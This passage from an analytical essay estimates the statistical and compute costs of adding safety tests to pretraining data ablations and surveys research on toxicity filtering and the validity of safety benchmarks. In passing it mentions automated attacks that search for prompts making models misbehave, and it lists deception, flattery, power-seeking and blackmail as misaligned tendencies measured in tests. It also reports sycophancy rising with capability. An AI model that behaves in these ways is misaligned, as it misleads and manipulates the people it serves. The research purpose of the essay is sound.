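where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The numbers work out as 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700 prompts.

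That is enough to show that these two models differ, but the difference might come from their seeds and not from their corpora. To attribute it to the data, the team has to train several models on each corpus. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to be detected, the number of models per corpus is

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / δ²

If σ and δ are both 1 point, k is about 16. If σ is 0.5 points instead, k falls to about 4. These figures assume that σ is known and that each model's toxicity rate is measured almost exactly. A team that has to estimate σ from the same few models needs one or two more. With 1,000 prompts per model, the error from the prompts adds to the seed variance and raises k from 16 to about 23. Extra prompts take little compute, but every extra seed requires another pretraining run.

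The real seed variance of a toxicity rate could be higher or lower than either figure, but a team may be able to estimate it without training more models. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of a billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied a lot across these models also tended to vary a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order). If this also holds for safety tests, a team could roughly estimate the noise of a toxicity test by running it on the late checkpoints of one model. That is uncertain, because the study's 30 benchmarks cover knowledge, math and code.

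The same calculation applies to capability tests. If scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 63 models per corpus. Dataset teams avoid this by averaging over many tasks, which cancels much of the noise. GneissWeb reports an average of 58.40 on the high-signal tasks for models trained on the new corpus and 56.26 for models trained on FineWeb, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.14. One model per corpus would have been enough to detect that 2.14-point gap.

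Teams also act on much weaker evidence. When Emami Gohari and colleagues chose between ways of combining their filters, the winning rule averaged 51.66 and the simplest alternative 51.18, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.53. By the same formula, with σ₁² + σ₂² in place of 2σ², confirming that gap would take about 11 models for each rule, but the team trained three. It then repeated the comparison with seven-billion-parameter models, a sensible way to deal with a noisy result, and got a similar gap in the same direction.

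### Noisy tests and uninformative ones

A developer could defend the criteria as sound statistics. If a score varies widely when the data hasn't changed, choosing a corpus by that score is close to choosing at random, and it would be odd to hold safety tests to a lower standard. This argument is right for ranking similar corpora. A toxicity test with a standard deviation of 1 point across random seeds would not help in choosing between 16 variants of a punctuation rule.

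But a test that is too noisy to rank similar corpora could still detect a large change. Suppose a new filter raises the toxic rate from 5% to 10%. By the first formula, detecting this takes about 430 prompts per model. By the second, it takes only one model per corpus, even with a seed standard deviation of 1 point. Refusal in a base model is different, because no number of seeds will make it informative without a short tuning run.

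Evidence from capability benchmarks also suggests that benchmarks shouldn't be chosen for low noise alone. Heineman's team defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst model divided by the average score, and its noise as the relative standard deviation over the final checkpoints. Neither predicted how often small-model results identified the better corpus, but the ratio of signal to noise did (a correlation of 0.79). ARC Challenge has high noise and high signal, while HellaSwag has little of either. A toxicity test might have a good ratio if corpora differ enough in how toxic they make a model, and there is some reason to think that models contain the relevant information early in pretraining. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) applied simple classifiers to a model's internal activations during pretraining and found that they could separate toxic from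 harmless statements even at early checkpoints, although this doesn't show how toxic the model's own writing tends to be.

Developers already make exceptions for noisy tests when they care about the result. Databricks' three-billion-parameter models did no better than guessing on some benchmarks, including MMLU. The company kept these benchmarks, knowing they added noise to the overall score, because they "measure performance on tasks we are interested in improving on". Magnusson's team likewise kept BoolQ in its ten-task average. Noise is a good reason to leave a toxicity rate out of the average that ranks corpora. But it doesn't explain why teams also leave the rate out of the results table, where they could print it with its standard deviation, as GneissWeb does for its capability scores.

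## The compute and engineering cost of safety evaluation

A team that has trained a model for a data ablation could report a toxicity rate, even a noisy one, alongside the capability scores. Expense is one obvious reason not to, and this explanation is easier to check than most because several teams have published their computing costs.

### What the training runs cost

The usual unit of compute is the H100-hour, one hour of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip. According to *DataComp-LM*, one training run in the DCLM contest takes 26 H100-hours at the smallest scale (412 million parameters), 240 at the next (1.4 billion), and 7,300 at the largest. The organisers' experiments used about 1.2 million H100-hours in total. Penedo and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 H100-hours to train the more than 70 models behind FineWeb. That is around 1,100 per model, much more than the 240 for DCLM's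 1.4-billion-parameter run, mainly because some of the FineWeb runs used 350 billion tokens rather than 28 billion.

The price of an H100-hour depends on who is buying. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an account of evaluation costs from the EvalEval Coalition, uses $2.50. Amazon's list price for on-demand use was $6.88 in September 2026, according to *AIProver* (2026), a paper on AI for formal mathematics. At those prices, one 1.4-billion-parameter model costs between $600 and $1,650 to train, and FineWeb's ablations cost between $200,000 and $550,000. (A company that owns its chips doesn't pay these prices, but it does give up whatever else it could have run on them.)

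### A toxicity test for one small model

Suppose a team wants to measure how toxic a 1.4-billion-parameter base model is. It has the model continue each of 10,000 prompts, which are sentence openings, 25 times, producing 250,000 continuations. Ten thousand prompts is more than the roughly 6,700 needed to tell a 5% toxic rate from a 4% one in the earlier example. Twenty-five continuations per prompt is the usual number for RealToxicityPrompts, whose metrics cover both the worst of the 25 and the overall rate.

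How long does the model take to write them? Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured something close to this. They drew hundreds of millions of answers to grade-school math problems from Pythia, a family of open base models, and published the approximate time for each model size on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100. A batch of 128 answers took 11 seconds from the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 7 seconds from the 410-million one. So the larger model needs

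250,000 / 128 × 11 seconds ≈ 21,500 seconds ≈ 6 A100-hours

and the smaller one needs about 4. That is 2.5% of the 240 hours it takes to train the larger DCLM model, and 15% of the 26 hours for the smallest. Both percentages are too high, since an A100 is slower than an H100.

This is still far more than the operation-counting rule from the first section suggests. If an opening and its continuation total 40 tokens, the whole test involves 10 million tokens. At 2N operations each, against 6N for each of 28.8 billion training tokens, that should take less than two minutes of H100 time. The measured figure is so much larger partly because a worked answer to a math problem is longer than the end of a sentence, and partly because generating text is inefficient. A chip processes thousands of tokens at once in training, but in generation it has to produce each token before starting the next, and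 it spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory instead of doing arithmetic. In the Pythia timings, the 1.4-billion-parameter model takes less than three times as long as the smallest model despite being a hundred times the size, which shows that much of the time is overhead.

The six-hour estimate could be too low because Schaeffer's team generated 128 answers to the same problem at a time, which let the software process the problem once and reuse the result. With 25 continuations per prompt, this reuse saves less computation. But the openings are short, so this probably matters less than the difference in answer length, and the true figure is likely below six hours.

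A team that only wants the overall toxicity rate can cut the evaluation from six hours to about 15 minutes by generating one continuation per prompt.

Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge take very little compute because the model only scores the answers provided and doesn't generate text. A test of 4,000 questions with four options each, at 150 tokens per option including the question, comes to 2.4 million tokens, or about 24 seconds of H100 time at training efficiency. Loading the model and starting the software would probably take longer.

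### Judging, tuning and attacking

A toxicity judge has to read and label the 250,000 continuations, which can take more compute than generating them. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compared Jev, a paid online model, with two open models on classification tasks. The open model with 27 billion parameters took 17.4 A100-hours to read 135 million tokens, and a much smaller one took 6.4 hours to read 126 million on an A40, a cheaper chip. A typical text-classification request to Jev had 559 tokens, including the question and the descriptions of the possible answers. If the toxicity judge needs as many for each continuation, it has to read 140 million tokens. That would take the 27-billion-parameter model about 18 A100-hours, three times as long as it took to generate the continuations.

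*GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer people's interests from their activity, has a similar ratio of judging compute to generation compute. Evaluating one 8-billion-parameter model took 54 H100-hours to generate the answers and 108 to judge them.

However, a purpose-built toxicity classifier can recognise an insult with roughly 100 million parameters instead of 27 billion, and it reads only the continuation, with no instructions. Paying for a hosted model may also be cheaper than running one. Jev handled 57,223 text-classification requests for $1.34, so 250,000 would cost about $6 at the same rate. The team would have to check whether Jev is accurate enough on toxicity.

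For a refusal test, the team first has to turn the base model into a basic assistant. The compute for this can be estimated from *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), which reports that further training of an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text took 8.4 hours on eight H100s. That's about 7 H100-hours per billion tokens, close to the 8 or so implied by DCLM's figures. A light post-training run might use 100 million tokens, for example 200,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and would then take about 0.7 H100-hours. Generating answers to 2,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, adds about three minutes at the Pythia rate.

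Comparing candidates on the refusal test only requires giving them all the same light tuning. Running a post-training campaign like Beam's for every candidate would make the test infeasible.

The team could also attack the tuned model with software that searches for strings of tokens that make it misbehave. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) generally used around a millionth of a model's pretraining compute, or less, on each example they attacked. Their Pythia models had trained on about ten times as many tokens as DCLM's 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the fraction would be about ten times larger for the DCLM model. Attacking 1,000 prompts would then take about 1% of pretraining compute, or 2.5 H100-hours.

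These are the costs for one model, using the expensive judge:

| Item | 1.4 billion parameters | About 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 240 H100-hours | 26 H100-hours |
| Writing 250,000 continuations | 6 A100-hours | 4 A100-hours |
| Judging them with a 27-billion-parameter model | 18 A100-hours | 18 A100-hours |
| Light post-training on 100 million tokens | 0.7 H100-hours | 0.3 H100-hours |
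| Automated attacks on 1,000 prompts | 2.5 H100-hours | 1 H100-hour |

Schaeffer and colleagues found A100s for rent at $1.39 to $1.79 an hour in November 2025. At those prices, and with H100s at $2.50 to $6.88, all the safety tests cost about $40 to $65 for the larger model, or roughly 4% to 7% of its training cost. For the smaller model, they cost about $33 to $48, or between a quarter and a half of its training cost.

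Safety evaluation takes a larger share of an experiment's cost when the model is smaller, because the cost of judging depends on how much text the judge reads, not on the size of the model that wrote it. A cheaper test also saves the most on small models. With one continuation per prompt, testing the 410-million-parameter model would take around two hours in total, about half of it for the attacks.

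### From one model to hundreds

DCLM ran 416 baseline experiments. If each had produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the full set of tests would have taken about 27 chip-hours per model, or 11,000 in total. (This counts A100-hours and H100-hours as equal, which exaggerates the total.) Many of the models were larger, and larger models take longer to test, but the compute needed for testing grows much more slowly than the compute needed for training. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters takes 25 seconds to write 128 answers, and the full set of tests would take about 42 hours, against 3,700 for training. Even if all 416 models had been that large, the tests would have taken less than 18,000 hours, or 1.5% of the 1.2 million that DCLM used. For FineWeb's 70 models, the tests would have added around 2%.

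Two decisions could raise this a great deal. The first is to test models partway through training as well as at the end. The second is to train several models on each corpus with different seeds, which teams may need to do before they can credit a small difference to the data. Assume that all the models tested have 1.4 billion parameters, and take DCLM's actual total as the cost of pretraining:

| What the team does for each of 416 experiments | Safety tests | Extra pretraining |
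|---|---|---|
| Tests the finished model | 11,000 hours | none |
| Tests 20 checkpoints of the model | 226,000 hours | none |
| Trains four models with different seeds and tests each when finished | 45,000 hours | 3.6 million hours |

Testing twenty checkpoints of a single 1.4-billion-parameter model takes about 540 hours, more than twice as long as training it. For a 412-million-parameter model, testing takes almost eighteen times as long as training. But a team choosing a corpus needs only the toxicity score from the last checkpoint, and perhaps a few earlier ones to estimate the noise.

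Teams that track their models through training limit the size of the tests. Penedo's team cut its larger benchmarks to 1,000 questions so that it could keep running them during training. Doll and colleagues saved 18 checkpoints for each of eight models, which gave them 144 versions to evaluate. One of their tests was HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a judge model scores against doctors' criteria. They used only 180 of the conversations because scoring more would have cost too much.

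Extra seeds cost far more than the safety tests, since each one requires another pretraining run. Four seeds per experiment would have quadrupled DCLM's training bill. But this isn't really a cost of safety evaluation, since detecting small changes on a single capability benchmark also takes extra seeds, and detecting a doubling of the toxic rate takes none.

### Why evaluation has a reputation for being expensive

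The best-known evaluation costs are those of HELM, a large collection of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022. It covers 42 scenarios and measures toxicity and bias as well as accuracy. According to the EvalEval account, evaluating each model cost $85 to $10,926 if the researchers reached it through a paid service, and took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours if it was open. Evaluating 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total. Even the lowest GPU figure is more than double the 240 GPU-hours needed to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model for DCLM.

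HELM's compute requirements are a poor guide to whether researchers can afford to evaluate the safety of every model in a data ablation. Most of HELM measures capability, and many of the models tested on it were far larger than the ones in an ablation, up to 530 billion parameters. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, that HELM's computation could often be cut by a factor of 100 or more with little effect on how the models ranked.

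Perlitz's team also said in their introduction that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than pretraining, a claim other writers have repeated. They didn't measure this but cited the paper on Pythia, whose developers released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all.

The figures above make the remark quite believable for small models with many checkpoints, though it doesn't apply to a team that tests each model once. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take around 2,500 H100-hours at DCLM's speed. Running the full set of safety tests on its 154 checkpoints would take about 4,200 hours. For the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, the toxicity continuations alone would take about 330 A100-hours. Training that model would take only about 25 H100-hours if the chips ran as efficiently as they do on larger models, but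 they wouldn't, so the real gap is smaller.

The EvalEval account argues that evaluation has become a bottleneck in AI research, but its largest cost figures are for agent tests rather than static tests, in which the model only answers a fixed question. In an agent test, the model works through a task such as browsing websites or fixing software over many steps, each of which depends on the one before. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at these tasks, or $1.84 per attempt. A single run of one agent through GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829. By comparison, writing and judging one toxicity continuation in the budget above costs less than $0.0002.

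Agent tests are also harder to shorten. According to the account, shortening can reduce costs by a factor of 100 to 200 for static tests but only 2 to 3.5 for agent tests, if the ranking of the models is to stay the same. Repeating each task eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

None of this applies to a data ablation, because agent tests don't work on small base models. The tests require following instructions, using tools and keeping track of a long task, and a small base model would fail so completely that the results couldn't distinguish one corpus from another. Even with an unlimited evaluation budget, an ablation on a billion-parameter base model can't show whether some kind of training text makes an agent more willing to deceive its user or exceed its permissions.

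Long answers also increase the compute needed for evaluation. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a study of how to score repeated attempts at math problems, used 7,445 GPU-hours for 192,000 runs, an average of more than two minutes each. Its models reason at length before they answer, using about 15,400 tokens per query. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model took less than a tenth of a second of chip time per answer, on average. An estimate of the compute needed to test an ablation model will therefore be about a thousand times too high if it is based on current reasoning models.

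The EvalEval account describes a third kind of benchmark, in which every evaluation involves training a model from scratch. For example, evaluating a new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes about 960 H100-hours. The account found no general way to reduce the compute these benchmarks require. Data ablations have the same structure, since the only way to test a corpus is to train a model on it. But teams already do this training to get capability scores, and adding a safety test to an existing model is static testing, the kind that requires the least compute.

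### Classifying the corpus

A team could run a classifier over the documents before training. Penedo's team selected the educational part of FineWeb by rating all 15 trillion tokens with a small model, which took about 6,000 H100-hours. Running a toxicity classifier of similar size would presumably cost the same, between $15,000 and $41,000. That is as much as 25 training runs at DCLM's 1.4-billion-parameter scale, and more than half the cost of running the full safety tests on all 416 baselines.

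A team that wants to remove toxic pages has to classify every page, but one that only wants to estimate how much of the corpus is toxic can classify a sample. Classifying a random 1% of FineWeb, which is still 150 billion tokens, would take about 60 H100-hours, and classifying the 28 billion tokens that one of the ablation models trained on would take about 11. Simpler classifiers, such as the two that Soldaini's team trained for Dolma, need much less computation per page.

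Classifying the text doesn't measure a safety outcome, as earlier sections explained, so it can't replace tests of the trained model. But this example does show how much compute a team will use to get information about its data. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100-hours on a filter because they expected it to raise capability scores, and it did.

### Engineering work

Compute is the easier part to price. Someone also has to get the tests working, and that takes people's time.

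Many safety tests are designed for assistants. A typical item is a harmful request worded as a user would write it. A base model often continues the text instead of answering, and a judge designed to label responses as help or refusal can't sensibly label the continuation. *DataComp-LM* avoided this problem by choosing 53 tasks that suit base models without any tuning. A team that wants to use a chat test has to put the request in a format that a base model will continue usefully, for example by placing it after a few sample exchanges. Those samples affect how often the model refuses, so the team has to pick a set, check that it works on several models and use the same set for every corpus. Alternatively, the team can tune each model first. That takes under an hour of chip time, but someone has to choose the tuning data and confirm that the resulting assistants are good enough to test.

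Judges cause more lasting problems. For years the standard way to measure toxicity was Perspective API, a free Google service that gives a comment a score between 0 and 1. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until 31 December 2026, and its operators won't help users move to a replacement. They handled access requests only until February 2026, so a team that began work on a toxicity test this autumn could not have counted on getting access.

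Even while Perspective was running, its scores were hard to compare over time, because its operators could retrain the underlying model whenever they liked. If a corpus scored better than one from two years earlier, it might have produced a less toxic model, or Perspective might have changed. A team can avoid this problem by scoring all its corpora in the same week, but the problem remains in a running comparison like DCLM's, where a new entry may be compared with a score from 2024. Capability benchmarks like ARC don't have this problem, because the right answers are part of the test.

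A downloadable judge with fixed parameters solves most of this problem, because anyone can keep a copy and run it again. Teams could also publish the models' continuations along with the scores. If the judge turned out to be poor, or a better one became available, other researchers could rescore those continuations without training or running the original models.

Choosing a judge also takes some work. Doll's team compared six candidates on 100 pairs of answers before choosing GPT-5-mini, which agreed with the strongest model available about as often as far more expensive judges did. This test was cheap, but it only measured agreement between models, and the team had no medical experts to check whether either model was right. For toxicity and refusals, most teams could run a better test, because people without special training can label a few hundred examples.

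Tests of hazardous knowledge, by contrast, are easy to score and take seconds to run, but their owners may not want to share them. A question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, together with its correct answer, is itself a small piece of hazardous information. Questions that appear on the web can also be crawled and end up in training data. DCLM asks every entrant to disclose how much its corpus overlaps with the test questions and provides software for checking, but entrants can't run that check on questions they aren't allowed to see. A trusted party would have to hold the questions and run the tests, which is a lot to organise for an open contest. Less sensitive questions on related topics avoid this problem but are a weaker measure of what a model could help someone do.

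This work needs people who understand both pretraining and safety testing, and such people are scarce. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs four weeks to choose the tests, adapt the prompts, check a judge and connect everything to the team's evaluation software. That comes to $16,000, though both numbers are guesses and a careful job could take longer. Testing all 416 DCLM baselines would cost about as much in computing, $17,000 to $27,000, assuming each has 1.4 billion parameters. A group that trains ten models would spend around $500 on computing and still need the engineer for four weeks.

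### Which costs could stop a team

Computing costs could plausibly put off teams that work with very small models and budgets. Karpathy estimated that training a model to GPT-2's level with nanochat cost about $73, and tests that cost $40 to $65 would nearly double that. A student who enters DCLM at the smallest scale is in a similar position. Both kinds of entrant could run a stripped-down toxicity test for a few dollars or less, but they would have to know how to build one, and neither contest's organizers expect that of them.

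Computing cost is a poor explanation for why the larger projects score their experiments on capability alone. DCLM had already trained its models and run RealToxicityPrompts on the final one, so the engineering was largely done. It could have run the same test on every baseline for around 1% of what it had spent on training.

The cost of a comparison has also fallen since then, because anyone can download the 75 finished billion-parameter models from DataDecide. At the Pythia rate, generating 250,000 continuations from each model would take about 370 A100-hours, or $510 to $655. Judging the results at Jev's prices would add about $440. Someone could therefore compare 25 well-known corpora on toxicity, with three seeds for each, for roughly $1,000 in computing. They would mainly need a few weeks of a competent person's time and an incentive to do the work.

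## Disagreement about which safety results to measure

If someone ranked those 25 corpora by toxicity, a reader worried about bioweapons or leaked phone numbers would learn almost nothing from the ranking. Many teams accept CORE, a single average, as a measure of capability, but safety has no equivalent, perhaps because researchers disagree about what it should include.

### Six things that "safety" can mean

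Researchers use the word for at least six properties of a trained model.

| Target | What a test counts | Does it work on a small base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Continuations that a classifier labels hateful, insulting or obscene | Yes |
| Social bias | Answers or word choices that rely on a stereotype | Yes, but scores vary a lot between seeds |
| Privacy leakage | Personal details that the model recites from its training text | Yes |
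| Hazardous knowledge | Correct answers to questions related to weapons or cyberattacks | Yes, if the model can beat chance |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Harmful requests that the model helps with | Only after light tuning |
| Misaligned tendencies | Cases where the model deceives, flatters, seeks power or blackmails someone in a test scenario | Mostly not |

Not everyone would accept this list. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that there is no widely accepted taxonomy of social impacts and that people disagree about what bias means. Their seven categories include bias, sensitive content and privacy, but also carbon emissions, financial cost and the working conditions of content moderators. They left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because those cover areas outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity.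 Someone who works on catastrophic risk might put biosecurity on the list and leave out most of the seven categories.

A single data decision can also affect several targets. Penedo's team deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately because this raised capability scores. Doing so also leaves more copies of pages that appear in many snapshots. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so this may make privacy leaks more likely. A filter for obscene words could reduce insults but also delete pages where gay people discuss their own lives, which might leave the model with a more stereotyped picture of them.

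### What filters do to toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured some of these side effects. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. The toxicity filters removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API's scale of 0 to 1. The quality filters used a classifier that favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

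They tested each model in three ways. For toxic generation, they combined three measures of how toxic the model's continuations were. For toxicity recognition, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples and checked its accuracy on four tests of offensive or hateful language. Third, they fine-tuned it to answer questions on many subjects. The table shows some of their results for C4 as changes from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

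| Filter | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

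The strictest toxicity filter roughly halved toxic generation and made the model about 5% worse at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss came from two deliberately difficult tests. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the harder one, but by less than a point on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. A company building a chatbot would probably accept this trade, but one building a content moderation tool might not. It could even prefer the corpus with the least toxic pages removed, which gave the best recognition scores.

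The fall in toxic generation may be partly circular, because Longpre's team used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to judge the models' output. A model trained without text that Perspective scores as toxic will naturally write text that Perspective scores as less toxic. But the effect can't be entirely circular, because C4's old list of bad words, which doesn't involve Perspective, reduced toxic generation by 25.6%. The harm to question answering is less certain. Longpre and colleagues note that it might come simply from having less text, and Soldaini's team found the opposite for Dolma, where the stricter toxicity filter generally improved task scores.

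The quality filters matter more for capability-only scoring, because a team that measured only question answering would adopt one. All four that Longpre's team tried increased toxic generation, by 7% to 11%. Part of the reason may be that high-quality text can also be offensive. Books, for example, scored high for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the Pile's other sources, and removing them from the Pile reduced toxic generation by 6.2%. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter that removed the highest-quality pages also increased toxic generation, by 9.7%.

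The increase could also be smaller than it looks. The paper reports two sets of results for a model trained on unfiltered C4, one with the toxicity filter results and one with the quality filter results, and they differ by about 4.5% on the same combined measure. Compared with the baseline reported with the toxicity filters, the quality filters would have raised toxic generation by only 3% to 6%. This is decent evidence that choosing data for capability can make a model more toxic, but training with more seeds would strengthen it.

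### When toxic data makes a safer assistant

All these toxicity scores come from base models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked what happens once developers try to detoxify the model. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan until these made up between 0 and 25% of the corpus. They trained a one-billion-parameter model twice on each mixture. Then they tried several treatments:

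- **Prompting.** They put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased before the text.
- **Steering.** They found the directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to toxicity, and pushed the activations the other way while the model wrote.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They trained the model on examples of good responses.
- **DPO, or direct preference optimization.** They trained it on pairs of responses, one better than the other.

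The next table shows toxicity on Toxigen prompts, from 0 to 100, for the clean corpus and the one with 10% from 4chan.

| Treatment | Clean corpus | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on the clean corpus is less toxic before treatment but more toxic afterward, whichever treatment is applied. A team that planned to use DPO and picked its corpus by the base model's toxicity would have picked the wrong one.

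Li's team explains this by how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, written as a vector of length 1, the team defines its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or with its exact opposite. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and adding examples of it reduced the entanglement. If a language model was trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may also overlap with those for unrelated concepts, so that pushing against it damages those concepts too. In the real models, toxicity was somewhat easier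 for simple classifiers to detect in the activations of the model trained with 4chan posts.

The 4chan model's toxicity score of 2.6 came after strong steering had damaged it, sharply raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. A fairer comparison is between treatments that do similar damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 19.8 at 2.88, so the 4chan model was still less toxic. But its advantage nearly disappears with supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also attacked both models with software that searches for harmful prompts. After strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but with 200 prompts that gap could easily be chance. C4 is also cleaner than most web text, and a corpus that already contains many insults may gain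 nothing from more.

Meta had already made a similar choice for a real product. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues write that they did no additional filtering of their pretraining data for toxicity because they wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering would erase some demographic groups. They also expected safety training to need fewer examples if the model had seen toxic text, but they based this on earlier research and did not train a filtered version to compare. They warned that people should deploy the models only after significant safety tuning.

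### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering can help. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a corpus and produced models that lacked knowledge of the subject even under attack. They suggest reconciling this with the results on toxicity by distinguishing knowledge from propensities.

Knowledge here means precise facts, such as which mutation makes a virus spread through the air. A model can learn such a fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing them should keep the model from learning it. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as insulting people or trying to help with a crime. It doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model could pick it up from all sorts of text. The model may even need to understand the behavior to avoid it.

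O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. A team could filter hazardous biology out of one corpus and toxic text out of another, train a model on each, give both models the same post-training, and see which of the two advantages survives. Some targets also fall between the hypothesis's two categories, such as helping with a bioweapon, which requires both willingness and knowledge.

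If the hypothesis is right, a single safety score would average things that respond to data in different ways. A base model's hazardous knowledge would be a good predictor of the finished assistant's, but its toxicity would be a poor predictor and might even be inversely related to the assistant's. There may be similar conflicts in later training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says recent studies found that training techniques meant to improve one dimension of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse, though these studies did not examine the choice of corpus.

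### Whether the tests measure safety at all

Even if everyone agreed to measure social bias, they would still have to agree on a test. The best-known objection to safety tests is that many mostly measure capability.

To check this, the *Safetywashing* researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, using the weights that made the combined score vary most between models. It captured about 71% of all the variation in the benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking.

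Safety tests vary widely in how strongly their scores correlate with general capability. The correlation is 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at only about 68% on average, so by this measure those two tests are closer to general capability than many capability tests are. The correlation is 76% for WinoGender, one of the few safety-related tests in DCLM's EXTENDED score. For BBQ, it is 77% when the passage contains the answer and −37% when it doesn't. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back what the user believes, gets worse as models improve (−67%), and hazardous knowledge of biology increases (−88%).

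That last figure means that a corpus that makes a model better at science generally will probably make it better at dangerous biology too, so a plain ranking of corpora by hazardous knowledge might be little more than the capability ranking reversed. The interesting corpora would be the exceptions, which improve a model's school science without improving its knowledge of pathogens.

These correlations come from models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. The models in a data ablation are much closer in capability, so a test like TruthfulQA may better measure other differences between them. Testing this would require computing the correlation on ablation models.

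A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), extended the criticism. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept rank models the same way. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, they often didn't. The race and gender versions of one bias benchmark agreed with each other more than two different gender bias benchmarks did. How a test was scored also predicted agreement better than the concept it was supposed to measure. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a better score on tests of harmful requests usually means a worse score on tests of harmless ones.

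Desai's team doesn't take this as proof that the tests are bad. Bias may be several different things, in which case two good tests could disagree.

Safety tests for agents also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models on three of these tests and got three different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of other agents, it correctly labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe, the worst result of the 18. A weak model may do well on AgentHarm partly because it can't finish the tasks.

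The study also found that a model could get a respectable R-Judge score without any judgment. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and a fraction p of its alarms are correct. Its score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

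For R-Judge, p is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower.

### A shared standard, but for assistants

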